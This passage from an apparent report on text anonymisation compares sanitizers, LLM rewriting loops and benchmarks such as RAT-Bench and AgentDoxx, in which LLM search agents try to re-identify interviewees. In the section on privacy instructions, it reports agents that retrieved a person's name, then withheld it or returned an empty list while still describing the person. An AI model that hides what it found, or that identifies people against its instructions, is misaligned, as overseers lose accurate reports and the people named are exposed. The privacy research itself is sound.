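The ICO recommends repeating the assessment when new attacks or new public data appear. It gives the example of an authority that releases annual statistics about a programme for three years, then refuses in the fourth because the programme has shrunk and press coverage has made the participants easier to identify. A publisher of interviews could also withhold its next batch, but it could not retrieve copies of earlier batches that people had already downloaded.

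## What happens when suppression, generalisation and swapping are applied to prose?

A publisher has to alter a text's wording to protect it before release. Agencies alter tables by suppression, generalisation, perturbation and swapping, and each technique has a rough counterpart in prose. The examples below apply them to the invented vet's record and to one sentence from her interview: "I took the practice on from Dad the winter the river came through the surgery."

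| Technique | Her record | Her sentence | What can go wrong in prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Blank her sex | "I took the practice on from Dad the winter [removed]." | Other sentences reveal what is missing |
| Generalisation | Replace 58 with "55–64" | "I took the business over from a relative the year the premises were damaged." | No standard list of broader terms exists |
| Perturbation | Change 58 to 56 | "I took the practice on from my uncle the autumn the roof came off the surgery." | The sentence is false and may contradict others |
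| Swapping | Exchange her town with a similar vet's | "I took the practice on from Dad the winter the surgery burned down." | The fire may point to another vet |

*Anonymization Methods*, a guide to the techniques agencies use most, classifies suppression and recoding as non-perturbative, meaning that they make data less detailed but leave them true. Likewise, the blanked and broadened versions of the sentence are still true of the vet, while the other two are not.

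### Blanks that the context fills in

Suppressing a value in a table works as long as nothing else in the publication reveals it. If an agency blanks one cell but prints the row total, a reader can recover the value by subtraction. Agencies therefore blank more cells, and they can calculate which ones are needed.

No such arithmetic exists for an interview. If the vet later mentions the tide mark behind the dispensary shelves, any reader can infer the suppressed detail about the river. The publisher would have to remove the tide mark too, and then look for any other hints of water.

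Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks*, point out that some tools give a phrase a replacement of exactly the same length, which helps an intruder narrow down what the original could have been. They also warn that visible gaps and labels mark a document as sensitive and may attract attacks.

One small test suggests that labels hide names and numbers well. In *SurrogateShield*, Jathanna (2026) gave Claude 100 chatbot queries in which labels such as "[PERSON]" replaced personal details, and asked it to recover the originals. Claude recovered 1.53% of them. Labels may hide other details less well, because an occupation or a flood is often easy to deduce from the surrounding words, while a phone number is not.

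### Counting the texts that a broader wording could stand for

Generalisation is easiest when values have an order. IHSN describes top coding, in which an agency replaces the highest values with a category such as "age above 75". For details that have no order, early researchers took broader terms from dictionaries and other databases that group concepts into categories.

One formal version of generalisation, from 2012, is t-plausibility. A document satisfies it if readers could produce at least t different documents by replacing its broad terms with more specific ones. If the publisher changes "Dad" to "a relative" and the flood to "an accident", and its database lists eight kinds of relative and twelve kinds of accident, the sentence could stand for 8 × 12 = 96 originals.

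That figure is too reassuring because it leaves out any connection between the two terms, or between them and the rest of the interview. The tide mark, for example, rules out nearly every accident except a flood or a burst pipe. *C-sanitized* makes this criticism and adds that users cannot easily choose a sensible t, since the count depends on the document's length and on how many terms the database contains.

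*C-sanitized* instead starts from something that must stay hidden, such as a diagnosis, and asks how strongly the remaining terms suggest it. It requires that no term, and no group of terms, reveal the hidden item c unequivocally. To measure this, it uses the share of web pages on which words appear:

information in c = −log p(c)

information that t gives about c = log [ p(c,t) / (p(c) p(t)) ]

Here p(c) and p(t) are the shares of pages that mention c and t, and p(c,t) is the share that mention both. The two quantities are equal when every page that mentions t also mentions c, in which case t reveals c completely. A publisher can be stricter by choosing a number α above 1 and masking any term that reveals at least 1/α of the information in c.

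Suppose that one page in 10,000 mentions depression and α is 2. The rule then catches any term for which at least 1% of the pages that mention it also mention depression. "Tired" and "tablets" might each fall below that limit, while the two together with "the doctor" might exceed it. Checking groups of terms is the method's main advantage over t-plausibility. It also takes a lot of computation, because the number of groups grows very quickly with the length of the document, so programs have to take shortcuts. *Toward sensitive document release with privacy guarantees* (Sánchez and Batet, 2017) acknowledged problems of flexibility, efficiency and accuracy, and proposed a version that was easier to adjust.

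Web counts work for a widely discussed illness but would be of little use for the link between the vet and her flood, which perhaps two pages mention.

### INTACT

A language model can suggest a broader wording for almost any phrase, including ones that no database contains. Pilán and colleagues use this ability in a method called INTACT. It assumes that a person or another program has already marked the phrases that need protection and given each a category. INTACT replaces names and codes with numbered labels, such as "PERSON 1", and shortens standard dates by rule, so that a full date becomes a month and year. It treats the other phrases as follows:

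1. A model reads the sentence and writes five truthful but broader replacements, ordered from the most specific to the most general. For "Catholic", the list runs from "Christian" to "believer in a particular faith".
2. The model then sees the whole edited document with one of these replacements in place, and makes five guesses at the original phrase.
3. If a guess matches the original, or shares a significant word with it, the replacement fails.
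4. INTACT keeps the most specific replacement that the model could not undo. If all five fail, it uses the category label.

In Pilán and colleagues' example, the model could not infer "Catholic" from "monotheist", so that replacement was safe. For the vet's flood, the first candidate might be "bad weather damaged the surgery". The model would probably infer the flood from the tide mark, so INTACT would try a vaguer candidate. Because the model reads the entire document, the test accounts for context that t-plausibility ignores.

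Pilán and colleagues tested INTACT on the 1,268 European court judgments in which annotators had already marked the personal details. They used Mistral 7B, a model small enough to run on a publisher's own computer. The most specific replacement passed the guessing test for 53% of the phrases, and all five replacements failed for about 22%. Human raters judged 93% of a sample of the replacements truthful, but only 81% less specific than the original. For "unemployed", the model produced "out of work", "jobless" and three more phrases that mean much the same. Such replacements protect nobody, but they pass the guessing test if the model happens not to guess the right word.

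To measure the remaining risk, the researchers trained a classifier on other parts of the rulings and had it match each sanitized judgment to a person. To measure usefulness, they had a program sort the judgments into four groups by content, and checked how closely the groups matched those it had formed from the originals. These are the results for a subset of 127 judgments:

| Treatment of the marked phrases | Match with original groups (100 = identical) | People identified, out of 127 |
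|---|---|---|
| Delete | 30 | 14 |
| Replace with category label | 64 | 17 |
| Replace with invented details (Presidio) | 66 | 15 |
| INTACT | 80 | 16 |
| Always use the most specific replacement | 90 | 18 |

INTACT kept far more of the content than deletion did, and the classifier identified only two more people. The guessing step, the most original part of the method, made little difference here. Skipping it and always taking the most specific replacement exposed another two people and kept the groups closer to the originals, although on the full collection INTACT did slightly better on that measure too. The guessing is also slow. Writing the candidates for these 127 judgments took about three hours, and attacking them took 15 to 20 times as long.

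Deleting every marked phrase still left 14 people identifiable, so much of the risk lay in text that nobody had marked, and INTACT can't help with that risk. In the vet's case, the hard part is noticing that the winter of the flood matters.

### Realistic substitutes

An agency that swaps households tries to change its statistics as little as possible. In the example given in the UK Data Service's *Census 2021 Outputs*, a household that keeps an elephant might be swapped with a nearby household of the same size that keeps a hippopotamus. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Annex A. Transparency of SDC methods and parameters* (2022), some at-risk households are swapped with households that are not at risk, so every household has some chance of having been moved. The totals for the whole district barely change.

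Swapping the vet's flood with another interviewee's fire would also preserve the totals, since the collection would still contain one flood and one fire. But people rarely read interviews for totals, and a historian who wanted to know how a flood affects a rural practice would be reading about the consequences of a fire.

Tools usually invent a substitute of the same kind, called a surrogate, instead of taking one from another document. Presidio can blank out the details and have a language model fill the gaps. The model isn't given the originals, so it cannot keep the substitutes close to them. Raters judged only 20% of its replacements in the court judgments truthful. It replaced Turkish, Polish and British applicants with Brazilian, Canadian and Mexican ones, which would ruin any study of how the court treats people from different countries.

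False details do less harm when someone can reverse them. Jathanna's tool replaces the real details in a question with surrogates before it leaves the user's device, then restores them in the chatbot's answer, so the user never sees the surrogates. Claude recovered none of the original values from 100 questions treated this way. The altered questions also stayed closer in meaning to the originals than versions that used labels instead, scoring 95% against 82% on an automatic measure. Readers of a published interview, however, would see the surrogates, because nobody would restore the real details for them.

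A surrogate can also match a real person. When a user asks about nearby restaurants, Jathanna's tool changes the house number by two to eight, which keeps the answer useful but may produce a neighbour's address. That is harmless in a restaurant query, but the invented fire in the vet's interview could seriously harm someone. If a surgery in Brackwell did once burn down, people there will conclude that its vet is the one with depression.

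Swapping census households also causes false matches, but these attach only a few categories to the wrong household. A false match in an interview can give someone a first-person account of an illness they never had. Pilán and colleagues use labels instead of invented names partly to avoid pointing to real people. A publisher that uses surrogates can search for accidental matches before release and tell readers that it has changed some details.

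### Deliberately false traits

*IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) rewrites text to make a reader infer a false value for a personal trait, changing the wording only as far as that requires. The user or the program picks the false value, such as a low income for someone on a middle income. One model guesses the trait from the text. If the guess is right, a second model rewrites the passages that gave it away so that they suggest the false value. The process repeats until the guess is wrong or the program reaches its limit.

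In a test on 525 synthetic conversations, an attacking model's accuracy was 71.2% before rewriting. It fell to 36.0% when a rewriting model only removed or blurred clues, and to 9.5% when that model also added a false value. Telling the rewriting model the true value as well reduced the attacker's accuracy to 7.2%.

The 7.2% figure somewhat overstates the protection, because the same small model, Phi-3-small, did both the rewriting and the attacking. When other models did the rewriting, Phi-3-small was right 13.5 to 15.4% of the time. On 196 real Reddit posts, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 12.8%.

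Very low accuracy can itself be a weakness. A coin toss gets a writer's sex right half the time, but if a model is almost always wrong, an intruder who knows that the writer used this tool can reverse the model's answers and be almost always right. Frikha and colleagues describe a similar problem with traits that have more values. Suppose there are five age brackets and the tool picks one of the four false ones at random for each post. After twenty posts, an intruder will probably have seen all four and can infer that the missing bracket is the true one.

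They propose letting the tool pick the true value with a fixed probability, which could also provide a formal guarantee like that of differential privacy. They left this for later work. Agencies have long used a version of this remedy for tables, called the post-randomisation method (PRAM), which changes categories at random with known probabilities. Analysts who know the probabilities can correct the totals, but not an individual life story.

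Whether the falsehood is acceptable depends on who chose it. An automatic judge of text quality lowered IncogniText's score for inventing information, and Frikha and colleagues reply that the writer wants those inventions. That is a fair answer for people disguising their own forum posts. But a publisher who did the same to the vet's interview would attribute to her things she never said, and a researcher comparing younger and older vets might put her in the wrong group.

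### One fact in many places

When an agency recodes age into bands, every age in the file changes at once. The agency can confirm this by looking at one column. Someone may still be able to infer approximate age from other columns, such as the year of retirement, but the agency has a complete list of columns to check.

The vet never states her age, but several details in her interview imply it. She has done thirty years of calvings, she took over when her father stopped, and she started in the winter of a flood that local readers can date. If the publisher changes "thirty years" to "many years", those readers can still work out from the flood when her career began. If the publisher moves the flood to a more recent winter, the new date contradicts the thirty years, and a careful reader will notice the edit.

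*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter example, in which a commenter mentions being nine when the first iPhone came out and being 25 now. A tool that removes only one of these remarks would score 50% on a test that counts phrases marked as revealing. It would not protect the commenter's age at all, because the other remark is enough to work it out.

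Some repetition is easy to handle. INTACT reuses the same replacement whenever a name or organisation reappears. Restatements in different words are harder, because a program has to recognise that the tide mark and the river refer to the same event. Even a thorough edit leaves most of the text unchanged. *Can text ever be truly anonymized legally?*, a guide from Norway's labour and welfare agency (NAV), points out that a text is a unique sequence of words, so an edited version will still closely resemble the original.

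### Guessing and rewriting in turn

A publisher can test whether a fact can still be inferred from a text, even if nobody can list every place where it appears. Staab and colleagues built a sanitizer around such a test. One model predicts the writer's traits from the text and explains which clues it used. A second model uses this output to remove or generalise the clues. The first model then repeats its predictions using only the new version. The process stops when the first model can no longer infer the traits or after a set number of rounds.

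In one example, the first round removed direct references to the writer's sex. The guessing model then relied on subtler features of the language, and the second round removed those.

The researchers tested the loop on 426 of the Reddit profiles from their earlier experiment. GPT-4 did the guessing and the rewriting, and also served as the final attacker:

| Version of the text | Traits that GPT-4 guessed correctly |
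|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| Microsoft's Azure masking tool | 66.3% |
| After three rounds of the loop | 45.3% |
| After five rounds of the loop | 41.6% |

The guesses were essential to this result. When GPT-4 rewrote the texts without seeing any guesses, five rounds protected the texts less than two rounds of the full loop did. Each round cost less than four cents per comment.

The loop removed precise details far better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 still got the country right 46.1% of the time, but the city only 1.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% after Azure's masking. This result is more useful than the average suggests, because knowing someone's country leaves millions of candidates. Some of the remaining correct guesses came from stereotypes. The model will guess that a writer who discusses shades of lipstick is a woman, even if she has removed every reference to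 being one. To prevent that guess, the loop would have to remove the topic of the post.

Using GPT-4 in every role could have made the loop look better than it is, although Staab and colleagues report similar results with other final attackers. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) later used GPT-4o to run the loop and a different company's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to attack the output. Gemini's accuracy fell from 68% to 26% on one set of synthetic texts and from 68% to 44% on another.

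Agencies work in a similar cycle, measuring the risk in a file, protecting the riskiest records, and measuring again. The main difference is the stopping rule. An agency stops when the estimated chance of identifying someone, calculated from everyone in the file, falls below a preset limit. The rewriting loop handles one text at a time and stops when a particular model no longer guesses correctly, which does not show how many people could have written the text.

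If the risk stays too high, an agency can also restrict access, but the loop can only keep rewriting. Each round removes more of what the writer said. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that a text that has been through the loop may still not be anonymous to a more capable attacker, or to one with background knowledge, such as a neighbour of the vet.

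## How much protection do text sanitizers give in tests?

The rewriting loop partly tests its own output, because it checks whether a model can still guess the writer's traits. Researchers have usually tested other sanitizers by having people mark the identifying details in a set of documents, then measuring the share of those details that the tool removes. This score is easy to calculate, but it is a poor guide to whether an intruder can still identify the person.

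### Counting the details removed

The Text Anonymization Benchmark, the collection of European court judgments, was built for tests of this kind. Twelve law students classified about 155,000 of its mentions of people, dates, places and other details. They judged 4% to be direct identifiers and 63% indirect, and left the rest visible.

Pilán and colleagues show how an overall score can mislead. Microsoft's Presidio removed 71% of what the annotators wanted hidden, but it fully hid only 46% of the direct identifiers. It missed every court case number, even though case numbers are public and identify the applicant. Direct identifiers are so rare that missing them barely lowers the overall score. A general-purpose tagger not designed for privacy fully hid 94% of the direct identifiers, largely by luck, because it masked long numbers of any kind.

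A tool that removes three of a name's four mentions scores 75%, but anyone can still read the name. Pilán and colleagues therefore count a detail as protected only if the tool hides every mention of it. They also score direct and indirect identifiers separately.

A sanitizer's test score depends on the annotators' choices. When several annotators worked on the same court judgment, they agreed on how to classify only about two-thirds of the details. Some of these disagreements are harmless, since there may be more than one good way to hide a person's identity. It is worse when all the annotators overlook the same detail, because a tool loses no points for leaving it in. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that this happens with hospital records. A local abbreviation for a hospital or a four-digit pager number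 can identify someone, but neither is obvious from a general list of identifiers.

Even a perfect score leaves some risk. In the tests of INTACT, a classifier could still identify some people after every marked phrase was deleted. The older score is still used, however. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) measures privacy on the court judgments by the share of marked details removed, and OpenAI evaluates its 2026 masking tool, Privacy Filter, on how well it detects personal details.

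### RAT-Bench

RAT-Bench, published in February 2026, instead measures the chance of identifying the person. Krčo and colleagues began with American census microdata and nine indirect identifiers, including date of birth, state, occupation and marital status. For each test case, they picked five of the nine at random and drew a person whom those five details would identify with probability above 0.9. They then invented one direct identifier, such as a phone number or an email address.

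GPT-4.1 turned each profile into a medical consultation, a chatbot conversation or a meeting. It wrote 100 texts at each of three levels of difficulty. At the first level, the text states the details plainly, as in "I live in the state of California". At the second, it states them in an unusual form, such as "cali". At the third, it only implies them, as when the speaker mentions taking BART, a San Francisco Bay Area train, to work. The third level has no direct identifiers, because a text can't realistically hint at a phone number.

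After a tool has sanitized the text, GPT-4.1 tries to infer the original details. The person counts as re-identified if the model recovers the direct identifier. Otherwise, the researchers use the correctness formula to estimate the chance that a match on the correctly guessed indirect identifiers would be right, and the attack succeeds if that chance exceeds 0.2. Correctly guessing only someone's state and marital status would not be enough, since many people share both, but adding the date of birth and occupation often would be.

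This scoring slightly favours the attacker because it ignores wrong guesses. A real intruder would not know which guesses were wrong and might search for a person who doesn't exist.

These are the re-identification rates for the main tools and for four versions of the rewriting loop:

| Sanitizer | Plainly stated | Unusual form | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Microsoft's Azure masking tool | 22% | 33% | 21% |
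| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with a masking prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Loop told exactly which 15 attributes to hide | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Loop told those 15 and ten others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Loop told five of the 15 | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Loop given Presidio's generic list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

Of the ordinary tools, Azure has the lowest rates for details stated in the text, whether plainly or in an unusual form, partly because it deletes so much. In one transcript it changed "know" to "k***", apparently because the word contains "now". GPT-4.1 with the masking prompt, a short published instruction to replace personal details with XXX, left more of the harmless text unchanged.

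When direct identifiers were plainly stated, most tools removed them, so the remaining risk came mainly from indirect identifiers. But masking tools look for names and phone numbers in standard formats, and they often missed unusual forms, such as a number spoken in words or a name spelled out letter by letter.

The rates for implied details are less reassuring when compared with the 32% for untouched text, which Presidio lowered by only two points. Most people in these texts were safe because GPT-4.1 could not work out the hints, but a better reader might. One masking tool left a rate of 37%, higher than for untouched text, which suggests that differences of a few points between tools are noise.

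Risk also grows with the number of indirect identifiers. When a text plainly stated nine of them and no direct identifiers, Presidio's rate reached 60%. When the nine were written in an unusual form, the rate exceeded 60% for all four tools in that test, including GPT-4.1. A long interview can easily contain nine indirect identifiers.

### Knowing the columns in advance

The rewriting loop's protection depended heavily on what the researchers told it to hide. With the exact list of attributes, it left 2% of people identifiable from plainly stated details. With a random third of the list, it left 44% identifiable. With the generic list that Presidio uses, it left 56% identifiable, which is worse than Presidio itself, and used far more computation.

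The loop tries to guess a list of attributes and removes only the clues to those. If occupation is not on the list, the loop can finish successfully while the text still describes a database administrator born on a particular day.

A statistical agency rarely has this difficulty because it knows every column in its file. The 2% result shows how well the loop can work when it also has a complete list of attributes. But Krčo and colleagues could supply that list only because they had built the texts from it, and they scored the loop on the same fifteen attributes. If the invented vet's interview were tested this way, the score would not reflect the flood at her surgery, because the flood is not one of the fifteen. A publisher who saw a rate of 2% could therefore release a text from which many people in Aldery would recognise her.

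A longer list seems to do little harm. Adding ten attributes that the test did not score raised the rate for plainly stated details from 2% to 8%, left the rate for unusual forms unchanged, and lowered the rate for implied details from 18% to 10%. Listing attributes also helped the simpler method in a trial on 50 texts, where naming all fifteen in the masking prompt cut GPT-4.1's rate for plainly stated details from 30% to 14% but barely changed its rate for implied ones. A publisher could therefore read a sample of its interviews and write a long list for that collection. For interviews with rural vets, the list might include family succession, damage to premises and the closure of local businesses. The publisher would still miss any kind of detail that did not appear in the sample.

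### Other attackers and other countries

Krčo and colleagues' rates come from attacks using GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, without web search. They also tried later GPT models as attackers, but some, including GPT-5, often refused to guess a person's attributes. An intruder with a stronger model that does not refuse would probably do better, especially on implied details.

Chew and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the attacker in their Malaysian version of the test. Again, a language model with a masking prompt did better than most conventional tools. In Malaysian English, Claude Haiku 4.5, given the same prompt as GPT-4.1, left 21% of people identifiable from plainly stated details and 24% from details in unusual forms. Presidio left 40% and 50%. Privacy Filter, which OpenAI describes as state of the art, left 18% and 59%, so it handled plainly stated details well but unusual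 forms poorly. In Malay, it left 42% and 83%.

Krčo and colleagues had found a similar weakness in Presidio. On a set of texts with plainly stated details, its rate was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 24% and 26%. A publisher can't assume that a tool tested in English will work in another language.

The Malaysian researchers also had trouble writing texts that implied details. In their first set, the attacker could identify only 5% of people, even without sanitization. The researchers strengthened the clues in 61 of the 100 texts by hand, which raised the figure to 35%. The rate for implied details therefore depends heavily on how strong researchers make the clues, and nobody has measured how strong clues typically are in real interviews.

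Both versions of the test use only people who were highly identifiable to begin with. Krčo and colleagues chose them to test tools on the worst cases and make the scores comparable. Presidio's 41% therefore applies to people whom five details would almost certainly single out, in short texts that a model wrote to include those details. It doesn't mean that 41% of Americans would be identifiable from a masked transcript. RAT-Bench is better suited to ranking tools than to predicting the risk of identification in a particular collection.

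### Search agents with known targets

RAT-Bench calculates whether a match would probably be right, but its attacker never names a real person. In tests on real interviews, the attacker does name real people, but nobody outside the publisher can check the names. In *AgentDoxx*, published in October 2026, researchers avoided this problem by writing interviews about real people whose names they knew.

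The researchers found 822 people who had invited questions on a Reddit forum, where they described their work and linked to public web pages. One model collected facts from those pages, and another used them to write interviews about AI at work, following eight questions modelled on Anthropic's interviews. Reviewers checked transcripts that two other models had flagged, and all personal names were removed before the attacks began. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones in a mixed set, and were right 49.3% of the time.

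The researchers then told fifteen attackers, each a language model in a particular setting, to identify the interviewees. Attackers with web search could make up to ten searches per interview, and the researchers blocked results from the original forum. The five best attackers each correctly named 47.0% to 48.3% of the 822 people.

An agent can get a person's name from a web page or from the underlying model's training data. To tell which, the researchers checked when each name first appeared. If an agent searched for a name before any result had shown it, the name came from the training data and the search only confirmed it. If a result showed the name first, the agent probably found it there.

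Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, recalled a name and confirmed it through web search in 22.4% of the interviews, and found a name through search in 19.1%. When the researchers reran it without web access, it still named 81% of the people in the first group but only 25% of those in the second. Google's Gemini models relied far more on finding names through search. Across all 822 interviews, three open models correctly named 15 to 28% of the people without search.

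The models matched the career described in the interviews to information about the person from other sources in their training data, which did not include the interviews themselves. Blocking web search or taking down a web page would not prevent this matching.

Agents that did search had the most trouble finding the right page. When the person's name appeared anywhere in the results, they answered correctly 91% of the time, but even the best agent retrieved the name for only 53.3% of the interviews. A sanitizer can therefore help a lot by removing phrases that make good search queries.

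### Six safeguards

The researchers tested six safeguards on 143 of the interviews, using twelve of the attackers:

| Safeguard | Characters changed | Mean accuracy of the 12 attackers | Accuracy of the best attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Named-entity masking with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Named-entity masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
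| Paraphrasing targeted phrases | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Redacting targeted phrases | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replacing attributes with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Privacy instructions to the model | None | 21.6% | 58.0% |

The mean includes some weak attackers. One had no web access and named only 11% of people even without a safeguard. An intruder would choose a strong attacker, so the last column is the better guide to risk.

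The first row already reflects some protection, because personal names were removed before any attack. Presidio removed little more, and at least one attacker still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews afterwards. Kimi K3 reached that rate alone, so on these figures the other eleven attackers identified nobody that it missed. A typical clue was a job description combined with a project and a time period, which contains few names to mask. Xin and colleagues found a similarly small benefit from masking in their linking test.

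Targeted redaction worked much better. The researchers gave a model the records of earlier attacks, including the agents' searches and findings, and had it mark the phrases that led to the person. They then trained a small open model to mark such phrases in new interviews. Redacting the marked phrases lowered the attackers' mean accuracy to 35.1%, while paraphrasing them lowered it only to 48.4%. A paraphrase tends to preserve the underlying fact, which an agent can still search for. The 143 test interviews were not used in training, but the attackers and the kind of interview were the same, so the method may do worse elsewhere.

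Substituting false attributes gave about the same mean protection as targeted redaction, with fewer changes to the text. However, the model that made the substitutions had the list of true facts about each person, an advantage similar to giving the rewriting loop the exact list of attributes. Even so, at least one attacker succeeded on 99 of the 143 interviews. The substitutions missed some true details. Several attackers also treated contradictions between the true and false details as transcription errors and kept the right name.

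Confusing an attacker can also harm other people. In the main experiment, when agents had the right name in their search results but settled on another answer, they named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

### Telling the model to protect privacy

The sixth safeguard leaves the text unchanged and adds an instruction to the attacker's settings not to identify or help identify anyone. Mean accuracy fell to 21.6%, the lowest of any condition, but results varied widely by model. GPT-5.6 Terra, set to reason at length, named nobody. GPT-5 Mini, set to reason as little as possible, still identified 58.0% of the people, down from 61.5% without the instruction. Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more people with the instruction than without it.

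Agents sometimes withheld a name that their searches had already found. The twelve attackers withheld a name in 989 of their 1,716 attempts under the instruction, and in 37% of those 989, the person's name had appeared in the agent's search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name, but it had retrieved the right one for 62% of the interviews.

This happens because an agent searches before it writes its answer. It turns distinctive facts from the interview into queries and receives pages that may name the person. The instruction reduced such searching, and the person's name appeared in the results of 43.8% of attempts, compared with 76.6% without the instruction. But its main effect was on the final answer. In one case, an agent included the person's real name in two of its eight queries, received eight pages that named the person, then returned an empty list. The company that runs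 the search engine would have received those queries, and anyone with access to the agent's working records could read the name.

The answers could also identify people. In 58% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, it still described the person, often with their occupation, institution and field of research. Someone else could use such a description as a search query.

Privacy instructions are useful to a company that wants to stop its chatbot from naming people. Ko and colleagues found that such an instruction reduced accidental linking during ordinary business tasks. But a publisher can't rely on these instructions, because it doesn't control the settings of an intruder's model, and an intruder who runs an open model can leave them out.

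### Who was in the sample

All 822 people had put information about themselves online and invited strangers to ask about it. Nearly half were journalists, filmmakers, or founders and heads of companies. The researchers warn against treating their rates as estimates for the general population.

The test of safeguards was even more selective, because its 143 interviews all came from the 506, out of 822, that at least one attacker had already solved. The five best attackers named at most 48.3% of the full set but more than 95% of this sample before any safeguard. If masking left 85.3% of the 506 exposed, that would be just over half of the full set, and the true share is probably lower because the sample contained so many easy cases. The comparison between safeguards is more reliable than any single rate.

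Real interviewees were much harder to identify. The researchers also ran their agents on Anthropic's 1,250 interviews and accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four attempts. They found 43 matches (3.4%), close to the 53 cases in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, which used the same interviews to test a rewriting tool against search agents.

Occupation made a large difference even among people with a public presence. Counting only high-confidence answers, attackers correctly identified 51% of professors on average, but only 6% of actors. A professor's employer, subject and publications are in public indexes and together usually fit one person, while an actor shares each film credit with the rest of the cast.

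## How much useful content does protection cost?

In the *AgentDoxx* test, redacting targeted phrases stopped far more attacks than named-entity masking did, but changed about six times as many characters. A character count does not measure whether readers needed the missing words. Statistical agencies face the same problem with tables, so they measure usefulness separately and plot it against risk.

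### The risk-utility map

Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes (2001) developed the R-U confidentiality map in *Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility*. Each point on this chart is a version of the data that an agency might publish. The vertical axis shows R, the risk that the release discloses something about a person, and the horizontal axis shows U, how useful the release is for legitimate purposes. The best position is the bottom right.

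Most protection methods have a setting that controls their strength, and changing the setting moves the point along a curve. Suppose an agency holds the incomes of 200 people and adds random noise to each one before publishing the file. A researcher wants to know the average income, and an intruder wants to know one person's income. Duncan and colleagues score both by accuracy, which they define as 1 divided by the average squared error. If the intruder knows which record belongs to the target, the scores are:

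U = n / (σ² + λ²)

R = 1 / λ²

Here n is the number of records, σ² is the variance of the original incomes and λ² is the variance of the noise. With σ² scaled to 1 and no noise, U is 200 and R is infinite, because the intruder reads the income directly. Adding noise lowers both U and R.

The agency first sets the highest R it will tolerate, then looks for the most useful release below that limit. For a limit of 5, Duncan and colleagues add noise with a variance of 0.21, which leaves U at 165. If an intruder cannot tell which record is the target's, they can only guess the average. R is then about 1 even without noise, so the agency could release the incomes unaltered.

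Agencies may set different risk limits for different readers. Shlomo (2010), in *Releasing Microdata*, describes expert panels that set the tolerable risk according to whether the public, researchers under contract or visitors to a supervised laboratory will see the data. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer add that utility must stay above the minimum users can accept. If no version of the data meets both conditions, the agency has nothing worth publishing in that form.

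A given method may also be unable to reach a limit. Duncan and colleagues applied their approach to the household incomes of part-time private school teachers, and required that an intruder's typical error be at least $5,000. To protect the highest income, the agency needed noise with 12% of the original variance, and the file kept 89% of its utility. No amount of noise protected the lowest income. It was only about $2,000, and the published figures could not fall below zero, so the lowest published figure was always close to the truth.

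Extra protection sometimes achieves very little. Researchers measured how often an intruder could link 771 unusual records in a housing survey after noise was added. Raising the noise variance from about 0.25 to 9 times the original variance cut utility from 0.81 to 0.10 but lowered the risk only slightly.

The map also helps an agency choose between methods. In *A Framework for Evaluating the Utility of Data Altered to Protect Confidentiality*, Karr, Kohnen and colleagues (2006) prefer one release to another if its risk is no higher and its utility is no lower. If it is also strictly better on one of the two, it dominates the other. The releases that no other release dominates form the risk-utility frontier, and the agency can ignore the rest. To choose a point on the frontier, the agency still has to judge how much risk is acceptable.

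### Measuring the usefulness of a table

One way to measure utility is to run the same analysis on the original and altered data. Karr and colleagues compare the confidence intervals, the ranges in which an estimate's true value plausibly lies. Suppose the original data give a range of 8 to 10, one altered file gives −12 to 30, and another gives 3 to 15. Both altered ranges contain the whole original range, but the first is so wide that it is almost useless. One of their measures therefore averages the share of the original range that the overlap covers and the share of the altered range that it covers. The first file scores 52% and the second 58%.

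*General and specific utility measures for synthetic data* (2016) describes a broader measure that does not depend on any particular analysis. The test mixes altered records with original ones and trains a model to tell them apart. If the model does no better than chance, the altered file probably resembles the original in most respects.

Karr and colleagues warn that a file that does well on a measure of one analysis may be poor for others without its users knowing, while a broad measure may give similar scores to very different files. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer object that these measures only compare altered data with the original. Losing half the utility may not matter if the original was very rich, but could make a poor dataset useless.

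### Measuring the usefulness of a text

The simplest measures for text count shared words. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) uses several, including ROUGE-1, which doubles the number of words two texts share and divides by their combined length. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) criticises such scores for reducing quality to surface matching. The invented vet's sentence about the flood shows why:

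| Version | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| "I took the practice on from Dad the winter the river came through the surgery." | 1.00 |
| "I took the practice on from Dad the winter the river never came through the surgery." | 0.97 |
| "I took over the family business after my father, the year our premises flooded." | 0.28 |

The second version scores almost perfectly even though it contradicts the original, while the third scores badly despite keeping most of the meaning. A low score also does not show that a text is safer. In an example from *Adaptive Text Anonymization*, the phrase "uni days" revealed that a writer had been to university. One model paraphrased other parts of the sentence, which lowered ROUGE-1 to 0.52 without improving privacy.

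A publisher can instead test whether the text still works for a particular task. *Tau-Eval* (2025) trains a program on original texts and records how much worse it does on altered ones. The result is meaningful if readers will use the text for that task, but it does not measure the loss of content the task does not need. For example, a program that sorts interviews by mood could do just as well if the vet's father were removed from the text.

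Another approach is to list facts in the original and check which ones a reader can still recover from the protected text. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) does this through question answering and reports scores of up to 0.95 for text in which a model had replaced the personal details. The result depends on who wrote the list and does not measure tone or phrasing.

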